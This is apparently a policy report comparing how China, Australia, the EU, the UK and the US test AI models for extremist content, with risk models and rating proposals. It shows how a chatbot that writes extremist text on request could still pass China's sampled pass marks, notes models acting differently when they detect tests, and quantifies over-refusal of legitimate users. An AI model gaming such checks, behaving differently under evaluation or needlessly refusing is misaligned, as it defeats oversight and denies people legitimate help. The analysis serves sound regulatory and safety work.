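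## What laws and official standards require before release

A developer can rewrite its own framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, but it has to follow the law in each country where it offers a model. China sets pass marks for the output of generative AI services. Australia regulates services according to the material they could generate, and the European Union asks whether the most advanced models could cause very large-scale harm. The same model could therefore pass easily under one set of rules and cause concern under another.

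### China's question banks

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, requires a security assessment of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, was the first detailed guide to that assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says it sets a clear standard for the assessment.

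The Chinese government issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. However, according to its introduction, it supports the filing and registration of services, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

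The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. "Promotion of terrorism or extremism" is one of eight risks in the first group, which covers violations of "socialist core values". That group also includes separatism, ethnic hatred, incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and the promotion of violence or pornography. The standard does not define extremism, and other Chinese rules use the word very broadly. For example, Xinjiang's 2017 regulation on "de-extremification" treats wearing a full-face veil as a sign of extremism. A high score on the Chinese test may therefore partly reflect refusals to write things that are not extremist under any of the UK, Berger or Schmid definitions.

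Providers test their models with three question banks:

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum coverage | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 50 questions on each of 17 risks, including extremism, and 20 on each of the other 14 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 on each of the 17 risks | 300 | At least 95% refused |
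| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 on each listed topic | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 90 per cent pass mark is in the main body of the standard. The other figures come from an appendix marked "for reference". Providers should update the banks at least once a month.

Suppose a company's chatbot writes any extremist text that users request but behaves fairly well otherwise. The company builds the smallest permitted question banks, with the minimum number of questions on extremism. A random sample of 1,000 questions from the first bank will contain about 25 on extremism. Human checkers fail all 25 answers and another 40 on other risks, so the pass rate is 93.5 per cent. The software check flags 80 answers in its own sample, for a pass rate of 92 per cent, so both rates are above 90 per cent.

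The company then samples 300 questions that the model should refuse, of which about 12 concern extremism. The model refuses 286, or 95.3 per cent, and answers the other 14, including all 12 about extremism. Finally, it refuses 13 of 300 harmless questions, or 4.3 per cent, so it passes every test despite refusing no requests for extremist content.

Chance affects the result only in the refusal test, where about a quarter of random samples would contain enough extremism questions to push this model below 95 per cent. In the first test, even if the sample included all 50 extremism questions, they would lower the model's score by only 5 percentage points. A careful provider could add more such questions, since the minimum coverage accounts for only 1,130 of the 2,000. A separate pass mark for each risk, with enough questions on each to make the rate meaningful, would be a more reliable remedy.

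The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so the 90 per cent figure measures the effect of safety training but not of the product's output filter.

The harmless questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. Their purpose differs from that of the harmless questions in most Western tests. The cap on refusals stops a provider from passing by making its chatbot avoid these subjects altogether. The cap does not specifically check whether the model will help a teacher explain how recruitment propaganda works.

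Unusually, the standard also sets limits for training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, at least 96 per cent of a sample of 4,000 or more items must pass a human check. The source limit would probably exclude a neo-Nazi forum but not a general crawl of the web. In the Dolma study by Nikolaev and Mattheis, no model flagged more than 0.7 per cent of documents as extremist under any single definition.

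The rules apply to organisations that offer a service to the public through a chat window or programming interface. It is unclear whether they cover a company that only publishes a model's weights, but they do cover anyone who builds a public service on that model. Providers must repeat their assessment after important updates.

### Australia's "high impact" services

Australia's eSafety Commissioner has legal power to set standards for online industries. The Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) covers a broad range of websites and apps so far as people in Australia use them, wherever the provider is based. It took effect on 22 December 2024, according to *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

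In Australia, a generative AI service is "high impact" if it lets users produce material with machine learning and can generate high impact material. High impact material is anything the country's classification system would put in its most restricted categories or refuse to classify. Australian law requires the Classification Board to refuse classification to a publication that advocates a terrorist act, so a chatbot that can write such a publication meets the second condition. "Impact" refers to the type of material, not to how many people it persuades.

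The definition excludes a service if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". Classification therefore depends on the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, so a provider has to test its safeguards to know whether its service is high impact. eSafety does not set a compliance rate that would count as immaterial.

The standard defines pro-terror material more narrowly than most definitions of extremist content. It covers material that does any of the following:

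- directly or indirectly encourages a terrorist act
- gives instruction on how to carry one out
- directly praises one, where there is a substantial risk that the praise might lead someone to commit a terrorist act.

It also covers material that a competent body has verified as pro-terror. Material is exempt if its availability on a service can reasonably count as part of public discussion, entertainment or satire.

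A model's admiring profile of a violent leader would fall under the third heading only if it praised an attack and the praise created the required risk. The leaflet that asks Parliament to deport followers of one religion would normally fall outside Australia's definition, although it meets Berger's definition of extremism. Australia's test excludes much of the milder material that a recruiter might use early on. But unlike the Chinese standard, it takes the likely effect on a reader into account, through its rule on praise.

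Providers of high impact services must regularly test the model for the risk that it generates pro-terror material, promptly adjust it after testing, and use systems that prevent it from generating such material. They must also make the model's outputs identifiable as AI-generated. If they become aware of pro-terror material that is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to the life or safety of someone in Australia, they must report it to the police or another enforcement authority. Services with at least a million monthly users in Australia must invest in better ways to detect and disrupt misuse.

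Most providers must assess the risk of terrorist and other seriously harmful material during the six months before launch, then rate their service as Tier 1 (high risk), Tier 2 (moderate) or Tier 3 (low). High impact generative AI services do not need this initial assessment because the standard already places specific duties on them. A chatbot whose controls keep it out of the high impact category could therefore need a formal assessment that a riskier chatbot does not. The riskier chatbot's provider must still prevent and test for pro-terror material, and must do a risk assessment if it makes a material change that could increase the risk.

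An accidental change may go unassessed despite that requirement. The July 2025 update that led Grok to praise Hitler restored old instructions by mistake, so nobody would have known to assess that change. The continuing duty to test the model is more useful in such cases, if the tests are frequent and use the complete product.

A developer that supplies a model to businesses has a much lighter burden. The standard places "enterprise" services in Tier 3, and one of its examples is a service that provides pre-trained models for a business to integrate into its own product. The business that offers the resulting chatbot to the public may have to meet the high impact duties, even though it knows less about the model than the developer does and has less control over its training.

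### Platforms that distribute models

Australia also regulates websites where users can upload and download models. These platforms must require each uploader to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use the model to generate pro-terror or child sexual exploitation material. If a platform learns that someone has used a model in this way, it must act, for example by limiting access to the model. It must also have systems to deter and disrupt such misuse.

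These duties address a gap left by tests of hosted chatbots. eSafety reports in a news release that Hugging Face changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about child sexual exploitation material. The new terms also cover pro-terror material. If Hugging Face does not act appropriately when users breach them, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

The duties do not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and their scope depends on which websites count as platforms. In documents published by eSafety (2026), GitHub, where programmers share code, argues that its service was not designed to distribute models and blocks files larger than 100 MiB, while models are typically several gigabytes. Under the standard's wording, a service qualifies if making models available is one of its purposes and users can upload them, so a small share of a website's activity might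 be enough.

### The EU's most advanced models

The EU's AI Act places special duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most powerful models and could cause significant harm across society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would therefore need

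6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

which is about one-fourteenth of the threshold. The models in the XGUARD study were of roughly this size, so even the one that complied with 97.3 per cent of the requests would probably avoid the systemic risk duties.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply with those duties. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, but a company that rejects it must show compliance another way. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

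The people who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that the computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and urge the European Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced ones. That would save smaller developers a lot of work but leave out older and smaller models that can already write propaganda.

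### Harmful manipulation as a systemic risk

A company that signs the Code must always assess harmful manipulation, which is one of four specified risks, according to CSET. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Appendix 1 of the Code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

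This description could cover a campaign that used a model to send extremist messages to millions of people, or a recruiter who ran thousands of personal conversations at once. But like METR's template, it probably leaves out a recruiter who grooms a few isolated people. A single leaflet is also unlikely to fit unless someone plans to distribute it widely.

Propaganda that falls outside the manipulation category could still be a systemic risk of another kind. The Code requires companies to look for further risks to public safety and fundamental rights, and recital 110 of the AI Act mentions the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. But to count as systemic, a risk must also be specific to the most capable models, so a company could argue, as under Google's framework, that its model adds little to what others already offer, at least for leaflets.

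### Tiers and acceptance decisions

In the full EU assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company must complete this process before placing the model on the EU market, and must finalise its written framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

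In the framework, the company has to define and justify its risk tiers, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. Samwald and colleagues let the company choose the tiers. One developer might put a model in its first manipulation tier if the model changes people's policy views more than professional canvassers do, a threshold that the models tested by Hackenburg and colleagues would already meet. Another might require evidence of lasting changes in behaviour and place the same models below its first tier.

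The regulator can question those choices, since it receives the unredacted framework. Measure 4.1 of the Code also limits them, because a company may use other acceptance criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, yet OpenAI's public Frontier Governance Framework sets no tiers for it. That seems to conflict with the measure unless the company has privately given the regulator more detail.

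The EU process can use evidence from human experiments, propensity tests, safeguards and incidents after release, which is much better than a count of refusals. But the result depends heavily on the company's judgment, and people outside the company and the regulator may never learn exactly which result would have stopped a release.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

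The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So far, the Commission appears to have announced no fines for failing to assess harmful manipulation. Two months is too short to tell whether it will challenge a company's tiers, and early enforcement may consist mainly of private requests for information.

Article 5 of the AI Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whatever the size of the model, and it could cover an extremist's recruitment chatbot. It helps little with classification before release, because the violation would usually lie in how someone built or used the system rather than in the underlying general-purpose model.

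### The same model under each regime

The table compares what the three regimes measure:

| | China | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of sampled answers that pass | What a service can generate and how well its controls work | Whether an advanced model could cause harm on a large scale |
| Treatment of extremism | A named but undefined risk | A definition limited to terrorist acts | Mainly harmful manipulation of large populations |
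| Numerical limit | 90%, 95% and 5% | None for outputs | Tiers chosen by the company |
| Evidence of persuasion | Not required | Relevant mainly to praise of terrorist acts | Central to the manipulation risk |
| Published weights | No clear duty unless someone offers a service | Duties on distribution platforms | Duties on the developer if the model has systemic risk |

A large hosted model might refuse direct requests for propaganda but argue for terrorist attacks when an operator's instructions tell it to. Gemini 3 Pro behaved somewhat like this in FAR.AI's tests on other violent topics. Tests using China's question banks would not reveal this problem if the banks contained only direct requests from users. In Australia, an argument that urged someone to carry out an attack would be pro-terror material, so the provider would have to prevent it even if it persuaded nobody. In the EU, the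 provider could treat such output as evidence of a weak safeguard and still accept the risk if experiments suggested that the model had little power to change people's behaviour.

Suppose a small open-weight model writes crude calls for violence whenever asked. A public chatbot built on the model would probably fail China's test if it also complied with most other harmful requests. Australia would require the platform hosting the weights to act once it learned of such misuse. The EU's systemic risk rules would probably not apply, because the model is too small.

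These results measure different dangers. A developer cannot use a Chinese pass rate to show that a model is below an EU manipulation tier, or an EU assessment of persuasive power to show that a chatbot meets Australia's duty to prevent pro-terror outputs. A developer that operates in several markets has to test for each separately.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law that requires developers to test a model's extremist output before release. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services, including social networks and search engines, to assess and reduce the risk from illegal content such as terrorist material. The Act covers a chatbot if, for example, it searches several websites or lets users share its output with other users. A one-to-one chatbot that does neither can fall outside these duties. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal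 content to all AI chatbots.

The Act's categories differ from the government's 2024 definition of extremism. A text can meet that definition by promoting an intolerant ideology without being illegal. A service that removed all illegal terrorist content could still produce persuasive material for an extremist movement.

Jonathan Hall KC, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, talked to user-created chatbots that posed as extremists. He pointed out in 2024 that only people can commit terrorism offences, and that it may be hard to identify a person who is legally responsible when a chatbot encourages terrorism. The person who created the character might not have intended a particular statement, and the developer might not have known that the character existed.

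In his annual report published in 2025, Hall suggested that the government consider an offence of creating or possessing a computer program designed to stir up hatred. Such an offence would be useful against someone who trained a model specifically to write racist propaganda, but harder to apply to a general-purpose model with weak safeguards, because its developer had no such aim.

### The United States

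US federal law does not require a developer to test for extremist persuasion. The First Amendment protects much extremist speech, including abstract advocacy of violence. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish such advocacy only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A law banning every output that a company calls extremist would therefore face serious constitutional objections.

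In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary risk profile for generative AI. It lists "dangerous, violent, or hateful content" as one of 12 risks, a category that includes making violent or radicalising content easier to produce and obtain. NIST recommends measures such as red-teaming and monitoring, but does not set a pass mark or require a company to delay a release.

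The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist groups use generative AI. The bill could improve the public evidence about misuse, which is currently poor, but it would not require developers to test or classify their models.

State laws leave a similar gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including some events that could kill more than 50 people. Its definition of catastrophic risk concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, serious crimes by models acting with little human oversight, and loss of control. It does not list persuading a person to join a violent movement.

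### Legal risks for testers

Testing a model for extremist content can produce text that is dangerous to share and, in some countries, illegal to possess. Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The Court of Appeal decided in *R v K* (2008) that the information must offer practical help, so the section does not cover text that merely encourages terrorism.

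A tester could therefore keep a purely persuasive leaflet without committing a section 58 offence, but might commit one if the model added attack instructions. This is easy to overlook in automated tests, which save answers before anyone reads them. Testers should screen propaganda outputs for operational material and plan how to handle any they find.

The law allows a reasonable excuse, and a 2019 amendment made clear that this includes academic research and journalism. The amendment does not mention commercial red-teaming. Because its list of examples is not exhaustive, a company's testers could still argue that they had a reasonable excuse, but they would have less certainty than a university researcher before starting work.

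Sharing propaganda creates a separate risk, because section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 covers people who distribute terrorist publications intending to encourage terrorism, or who are reckless about whether they do so. Sending an output to a qualified reviewer under controlled conditions is very different from posting it on a public website, but a tester should still record why each recipient needs the text and make clear that the organisation does not endorse it.

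Australia's possession rules cover more persuasive material. Since January 2024 it has been an offence to possess certain violent extremist material obtained online, including material that encourages serious violence for a political, religious or ideological cause. Some research and public-interest work has a defence, but the conduct must be necessary or reasonable for that purpose. A team with members in London and Sydney therefore cannot assume that a file held lawfully in one city can lawfully be sent to the other.

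The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online exempts material shared for genuine research, education or journalism. However, the regulation mainly governs removal by hosting services and does not provide a general defence to national criminal offences. In the United States, writing or possessing propaganda is usually lawful, but producing it in coordination with a designated foreign terrorist organisation can be a crime.

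In November 2025 the UK government proposed a clearer exemption for another kind of testing, through amendments that would let authorised organisations test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. The proposal did not cover terrorist material. Testers need an exemption more for child sexual abuse images than for terrorist material, because creating or possessing such images is illegal even when they contain no practical instructions.

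A similar scheme for terrorism could authorise named testers, require secure storage, and limit who may read the outputs. It would help companies most when they test models without safeguards, since those models are the most likely to add operational advice to propaganda. Without such a scheme, a cautious company may use milder prompts, which can make the model look safer than it is. It may also delete outputs immediately, and if it keeps only the judge model's labels, nobody can later check whether they were right.

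## How well a class assigned before release predicts harm

A model's propaganda can contribute to violence only if someone asks for it, the model produces it, and it reaches readers. It then has to change some of those readers more than existing propaganda would have, and a few of them have to act. A risk class is in effect a forecast about all of these steps, but developers can test only some of them before release.

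### The evidence for each link

Propaganda from Islamic State supporters and European far-right groups shows that people ask models for extremist material. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people do this, and the number can't be estimated from Google's 258 user reports.

The evidence is by far the best for the supply link, because compliance tests and the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measure it directly. But the compliance rate for single, plain requests understates what a persistent user can obtain.

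Evidence about reach is patchy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, conclude that people already use AI to manipulate others, but not yet widely. They note that distributing content often costs more than producing it, so free text may save a propagandist only the smaller expense. They also cite a finding that about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated, though that figure would not include AI text that nobody recognised as such.

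The closest evidence on whether AI text is more persuasive than existing propaganda is an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues summarise. AI-written political propaganda raised readers' agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. These similar effects suggest that the model would mainly increase the volume of propaganda. The experiment did not test calls to violence, and newer models may be more persuasive. In another study, persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training.

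There is no comparable evidence that persuasion leads to violence. Experiments have not measured behavior beyond signing petitions and making small payments, and no study appears to have traced an attack to AI-written propaganda.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented. They describe a hypothetical model over one year and show how the links combine:

extra attackers = people who ask × share supplied × readers each × extra share persuaded × share who act.

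The last column holds every other link at its middle value.

| Link | Low | Middle | High | Extra attackers if only this link varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask for propaganda | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0003 to 0.03 |
| Share who get usable text | 10% | 30% | 90% | 0.001 to 0.009 |
| Attentive readers each person reaches | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0003 to 0.03 |
| Readers persuaded of violence who would not have been by existing propaganda | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00003 to 0.3 |
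| Share of those who attack someone | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0003 to 0.03 |

The middle values give 0.003 extra attackers a year, or about one every 300 years. Using all the low values gives one hundred-millionth of an attacker a year, and using all the high values gives 900. An extra 900 attackers a year would be hard to miss, so the high values can't all be right for any model already in wide use.

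The guesses are also unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the links vary independently on a logarithmic scale, and each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the result has a 90 per cent chance of lying between about 0.000006 and 1.5, which is still a 240,000-fold range. Uncertainty about the extra persuasive effect accounts for 55 per cent of the spread (measured as variance), and uncertainty about whether the model supplies the text accounts for 3 per cent. The extra effect could be zero if the new text only replaces old propaganda that worked just as well.

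Compliance tests therefore measure the factor that adds least to the uncertainty in this example. They are still worth running, because the compliance rate is the factor a developer can most easily change. Cutting it from 90 to 10 per cent divides the expected harm by nine, whatever the other values are.

Long conversations would need a separate calculation. A chatbot reaches far fewer people through them than a popular post does, but experiments suggest that it could change each person's views more.

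A serious estimate would replace the invented numbers with historical ones where they exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating what the risk would be without language models, from past rates, case studies and expert judgement, and then adding the model's effect. To check the expert review, the researchers asked a cybersecurity specialist to assess twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. Such checks would be even more necessary in estimating extremist persuasion this way, because the most uncertain step would have to rely on expert guesses.

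### Checking a class against the record

Regulators would learn almost nothing from comparing the violence caused by models in high and low classes, because such harm is so rare. If ten models in the high class each had an expected 0.03 extra attackers a year, ten times the middle estimate above, there would be about a 74 per cent chance that none of them led to an extra attacker in a given year. A year without one would therefore be little evidence that the class was too high.

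A company could better check a class by counting more common events, such as confirmed requests for propaganda, accounts it closed for making such requests, and published material it traced to its model. If these were no more frequent for models in a high class than for models in lower classes, the classification would be suspect. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is currently no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release.

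Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative techniques a model used did not consistently predict how far it changed people's minds. Counting these techniques would be easier than measuring persuasion directly, but it is not a reliable substitute.

### When equally capable models are already public

A developer may accept that AI propaganda is dangerous but argue that its own model adds little risk, because a propagandist it refuses can use another model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a new model offers more than existing tools do (*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,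 referred to some comparison with competitors' models.

Before OpenAI relaxes a safeguard, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But these conditions apply only to the risks OpenAI tracks, which no longer include persuasion.

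The argument has some force for leaflets and posts. Ruiz and colleagues found many downloadable models that would write inflammatory political posts on request, so a refusal from a hosted chatbot may delay a propagandist only briefly. The argument is weaker for long conversations, where the quality of the model probably matters more. Models differed widely in persuasiveness in experiments by Costello and colleagues, so the available substitute may be much less persuasive.

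Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold if weaker safeguards are to leave the risk of misuse unchanged:

- The misuser knows about the riskier model.
- Switching to it is easy.
- Using two models together brings no extra benefit.

They doubt the first two and think the third is unlikely to hold. An extremist might know only the most famous chatbot, or find a downloaded model too hard to run. One model might write well in English while another translates better into the intended readers' language. A popular chatbot can also influence people who never looked for propaganda, as Grok's public replies could have done, so its risk grows with its number of users, regardless of its rivals.

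*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports judging open-weight models by the risk they add, but notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. It also proposes lighter checks for releases well below the frontier, which seem poorly suited to propaganda because a small, old model may write it well enough.

The main objection is that developers can use each release to justify the next. If every new model adds 5 per cent to the total risk from those already available, each developer can call its own contribution small. After 20 releases, the total risk is about 2.7 times the original (1.05²⁰). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this reasoning a "slippery slope" when developers apply it to open-weight models. Companies may even count releases that have not happened yet. *Risk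 thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a superficially similar rule in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. But safety-critical industries usually work from a stable baseline, whereas a careless AI release can lower the standard for everyone else. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

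Using a fixed baseline would remove much of the problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Google uses the first comparison for its manipulation threshold and can use the second when it judges residual risk. Publishing the two results separately would let outsiders see how much a reassuring result depended on rivals having already released risky models.

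Comparing a model with its competitors is useful for deciding where an extra safeguard would prevent the most harm, but it is a poor basis for assigning the model's risk class, because the class would then fall whenever a competitor released a riskier model.

### Rating a model too low or too high

If a class is too low, the developer may release a model without the safeguards it needs. A class that is too high causes harm that is less visible. Researchers may lose access to the model. It may refuse to explain a slogan to a moderator or help a journalist summarise a terrorism trial, and it may treat a dissident's lawful criticism of a government as extremism.

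Legitimate users probably far outnumber propagandists, so a small change in a filter can affect many legitimate users. If 50 of 10,000 requests about extremism come from propagandists, a filter that blocks 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest stops 45 harmful requests and about 500 legitimate ones. If a high risk class leads the company to tighten the filter until it blocks 98 per cent of the propagandists' requests and 20 per cent of the rest, it stops four more harmful requests and about 1,500 more legitimate ones.

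Restricting a persuasive model can also prevent its use against extremism. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,190 people in which short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, an effect still present two months later. They expect measures against manipulation to also limit some beneficial uses, including in education.

There is little published evidence on who meets needless refusals about extremism, particularly outside English. When moderating content during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, according to a 2022 review it commissioned from the consultancy BSR. AI safeguards could fail in a similar way, since a judge model may lack the local knowledge that even Mattheis sometimes needed in the Dolma study.

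Speakers of less-tested languages may face both more refusals of harmless questions and weaker protection from propaganda. Bengio and colleagues report that models perform worse in languages that were rare in their training data, and that safeguards sometimes fail in those languages. Tech Against Terrorism put its questions to models only in English, so its scores don't measure either problem in other languages. A developer could at least limit each class to the languages it tested, and report both needless refusals and harmful answers for each language.

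Assigning too high a class and assigning too low a class are not equally serious errors in every release. A company can loosen an over-strict filter on a hosted model within days, so caution does fairly little harm if the company listens to complaints. Once weights are published, the company cannot correct the error of having assigned too low a class.

### The gap between tests and real use

Test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Some tests measure the wrong ability, and no test covers everything that users will try. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories. They still scored about the same as more reliable models on standard benchmarks.

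Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025 and found that this had become more common, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* repeated the warning later in 2026. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than it looks unless the test conversations are hard to distinguish from real ones.

Updates to a model can widen the gap between the class it was assigned before release and the harm it later does. Kowal and colleagues tested successive versions of Gemini Pro released over about a year. How often the model tried to persuade people on plainly harmful topics rose and fell sharply between versions, with no overall trend towards refusal. Some of those versions are no longer available, so nobody outside Google can repeat the tests on them.

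Google DeepMind decides whether a new version needs a full assessment based partly on its size, its origin and its scores on general benchmarks. This check could miss a change like the one in the warmth study, where benchmark scores barely moved. It would make more sense for a developer to run APE, which takes minutes, after every change to the weights, the system prompt or the default reasoning setting, and to repeat expensive human trials only when a model becomes more capable.

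### Separate ratings

A single class combines properties that do not rise and fall together. An alternative is to rate three of them separately: how persuasive a model is, how willing it is to produce extremist material, and how well its safeguards resist alteration. The table shows the published results that would inform these ratings for four models. The first column of figures comes from the experiments by Costello and colleagues, and the second from the APE tests by Kowal and colleagues.

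| Model | Rise in conspiracy belief (points) | Attempt rate on plainly harmful topics | Resistance to alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 59 to 69% | Low: retraining removed its safeguards |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25 to 90%, depending on reasoning setting | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Unknown (Opus 4.5: near 0) | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not tested | Near 0 | Low: anyone can retrain it |

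Only GPT-4o's row is complete, and GPT-4o is an old model. A single average could also mislead, since Llama's attempt rate is low but its users can change it. For any model with published weights, the class should depend mainly on persuasive power, because users can change the model's willingness. For a hosted model, willingness matters much more, as does whether customers can retrain the model on the provider's servers.

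Some organisations already rate models separately for each subject. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses models in seven risk areas and assigns them to a coloured zone in each. It found that none had crossed a red line. A colour for each subject is better than one for the whole model, but a persuasive model that refuses and a clumsy one that complies could still get the same colour. The laboratory also acknowledges that static tests miss the cumulative effect of help given over a long period, which is how a recruiter would use a chatbot.

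Separate ratings also have problems. The rating for persuasive power would have to come from experiments on milder topics. Resistance to alteration is hard to express on a scale, since someone with enough time and money can probably retrain any downloadable model. Testers could report how much time and money a skilled team needed to retrain a model, without publishing the team's method. Companies might also advertise their best rating and omit the others, so a regulator would have to require them to publish all three together.

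Each rating could then have its own expiry condition. A willingness rating would expire after any update to the model, a persuasive power rating after the model became more capable, and a rating for resistance to alteration when the company opened a retraining service or published the weights.
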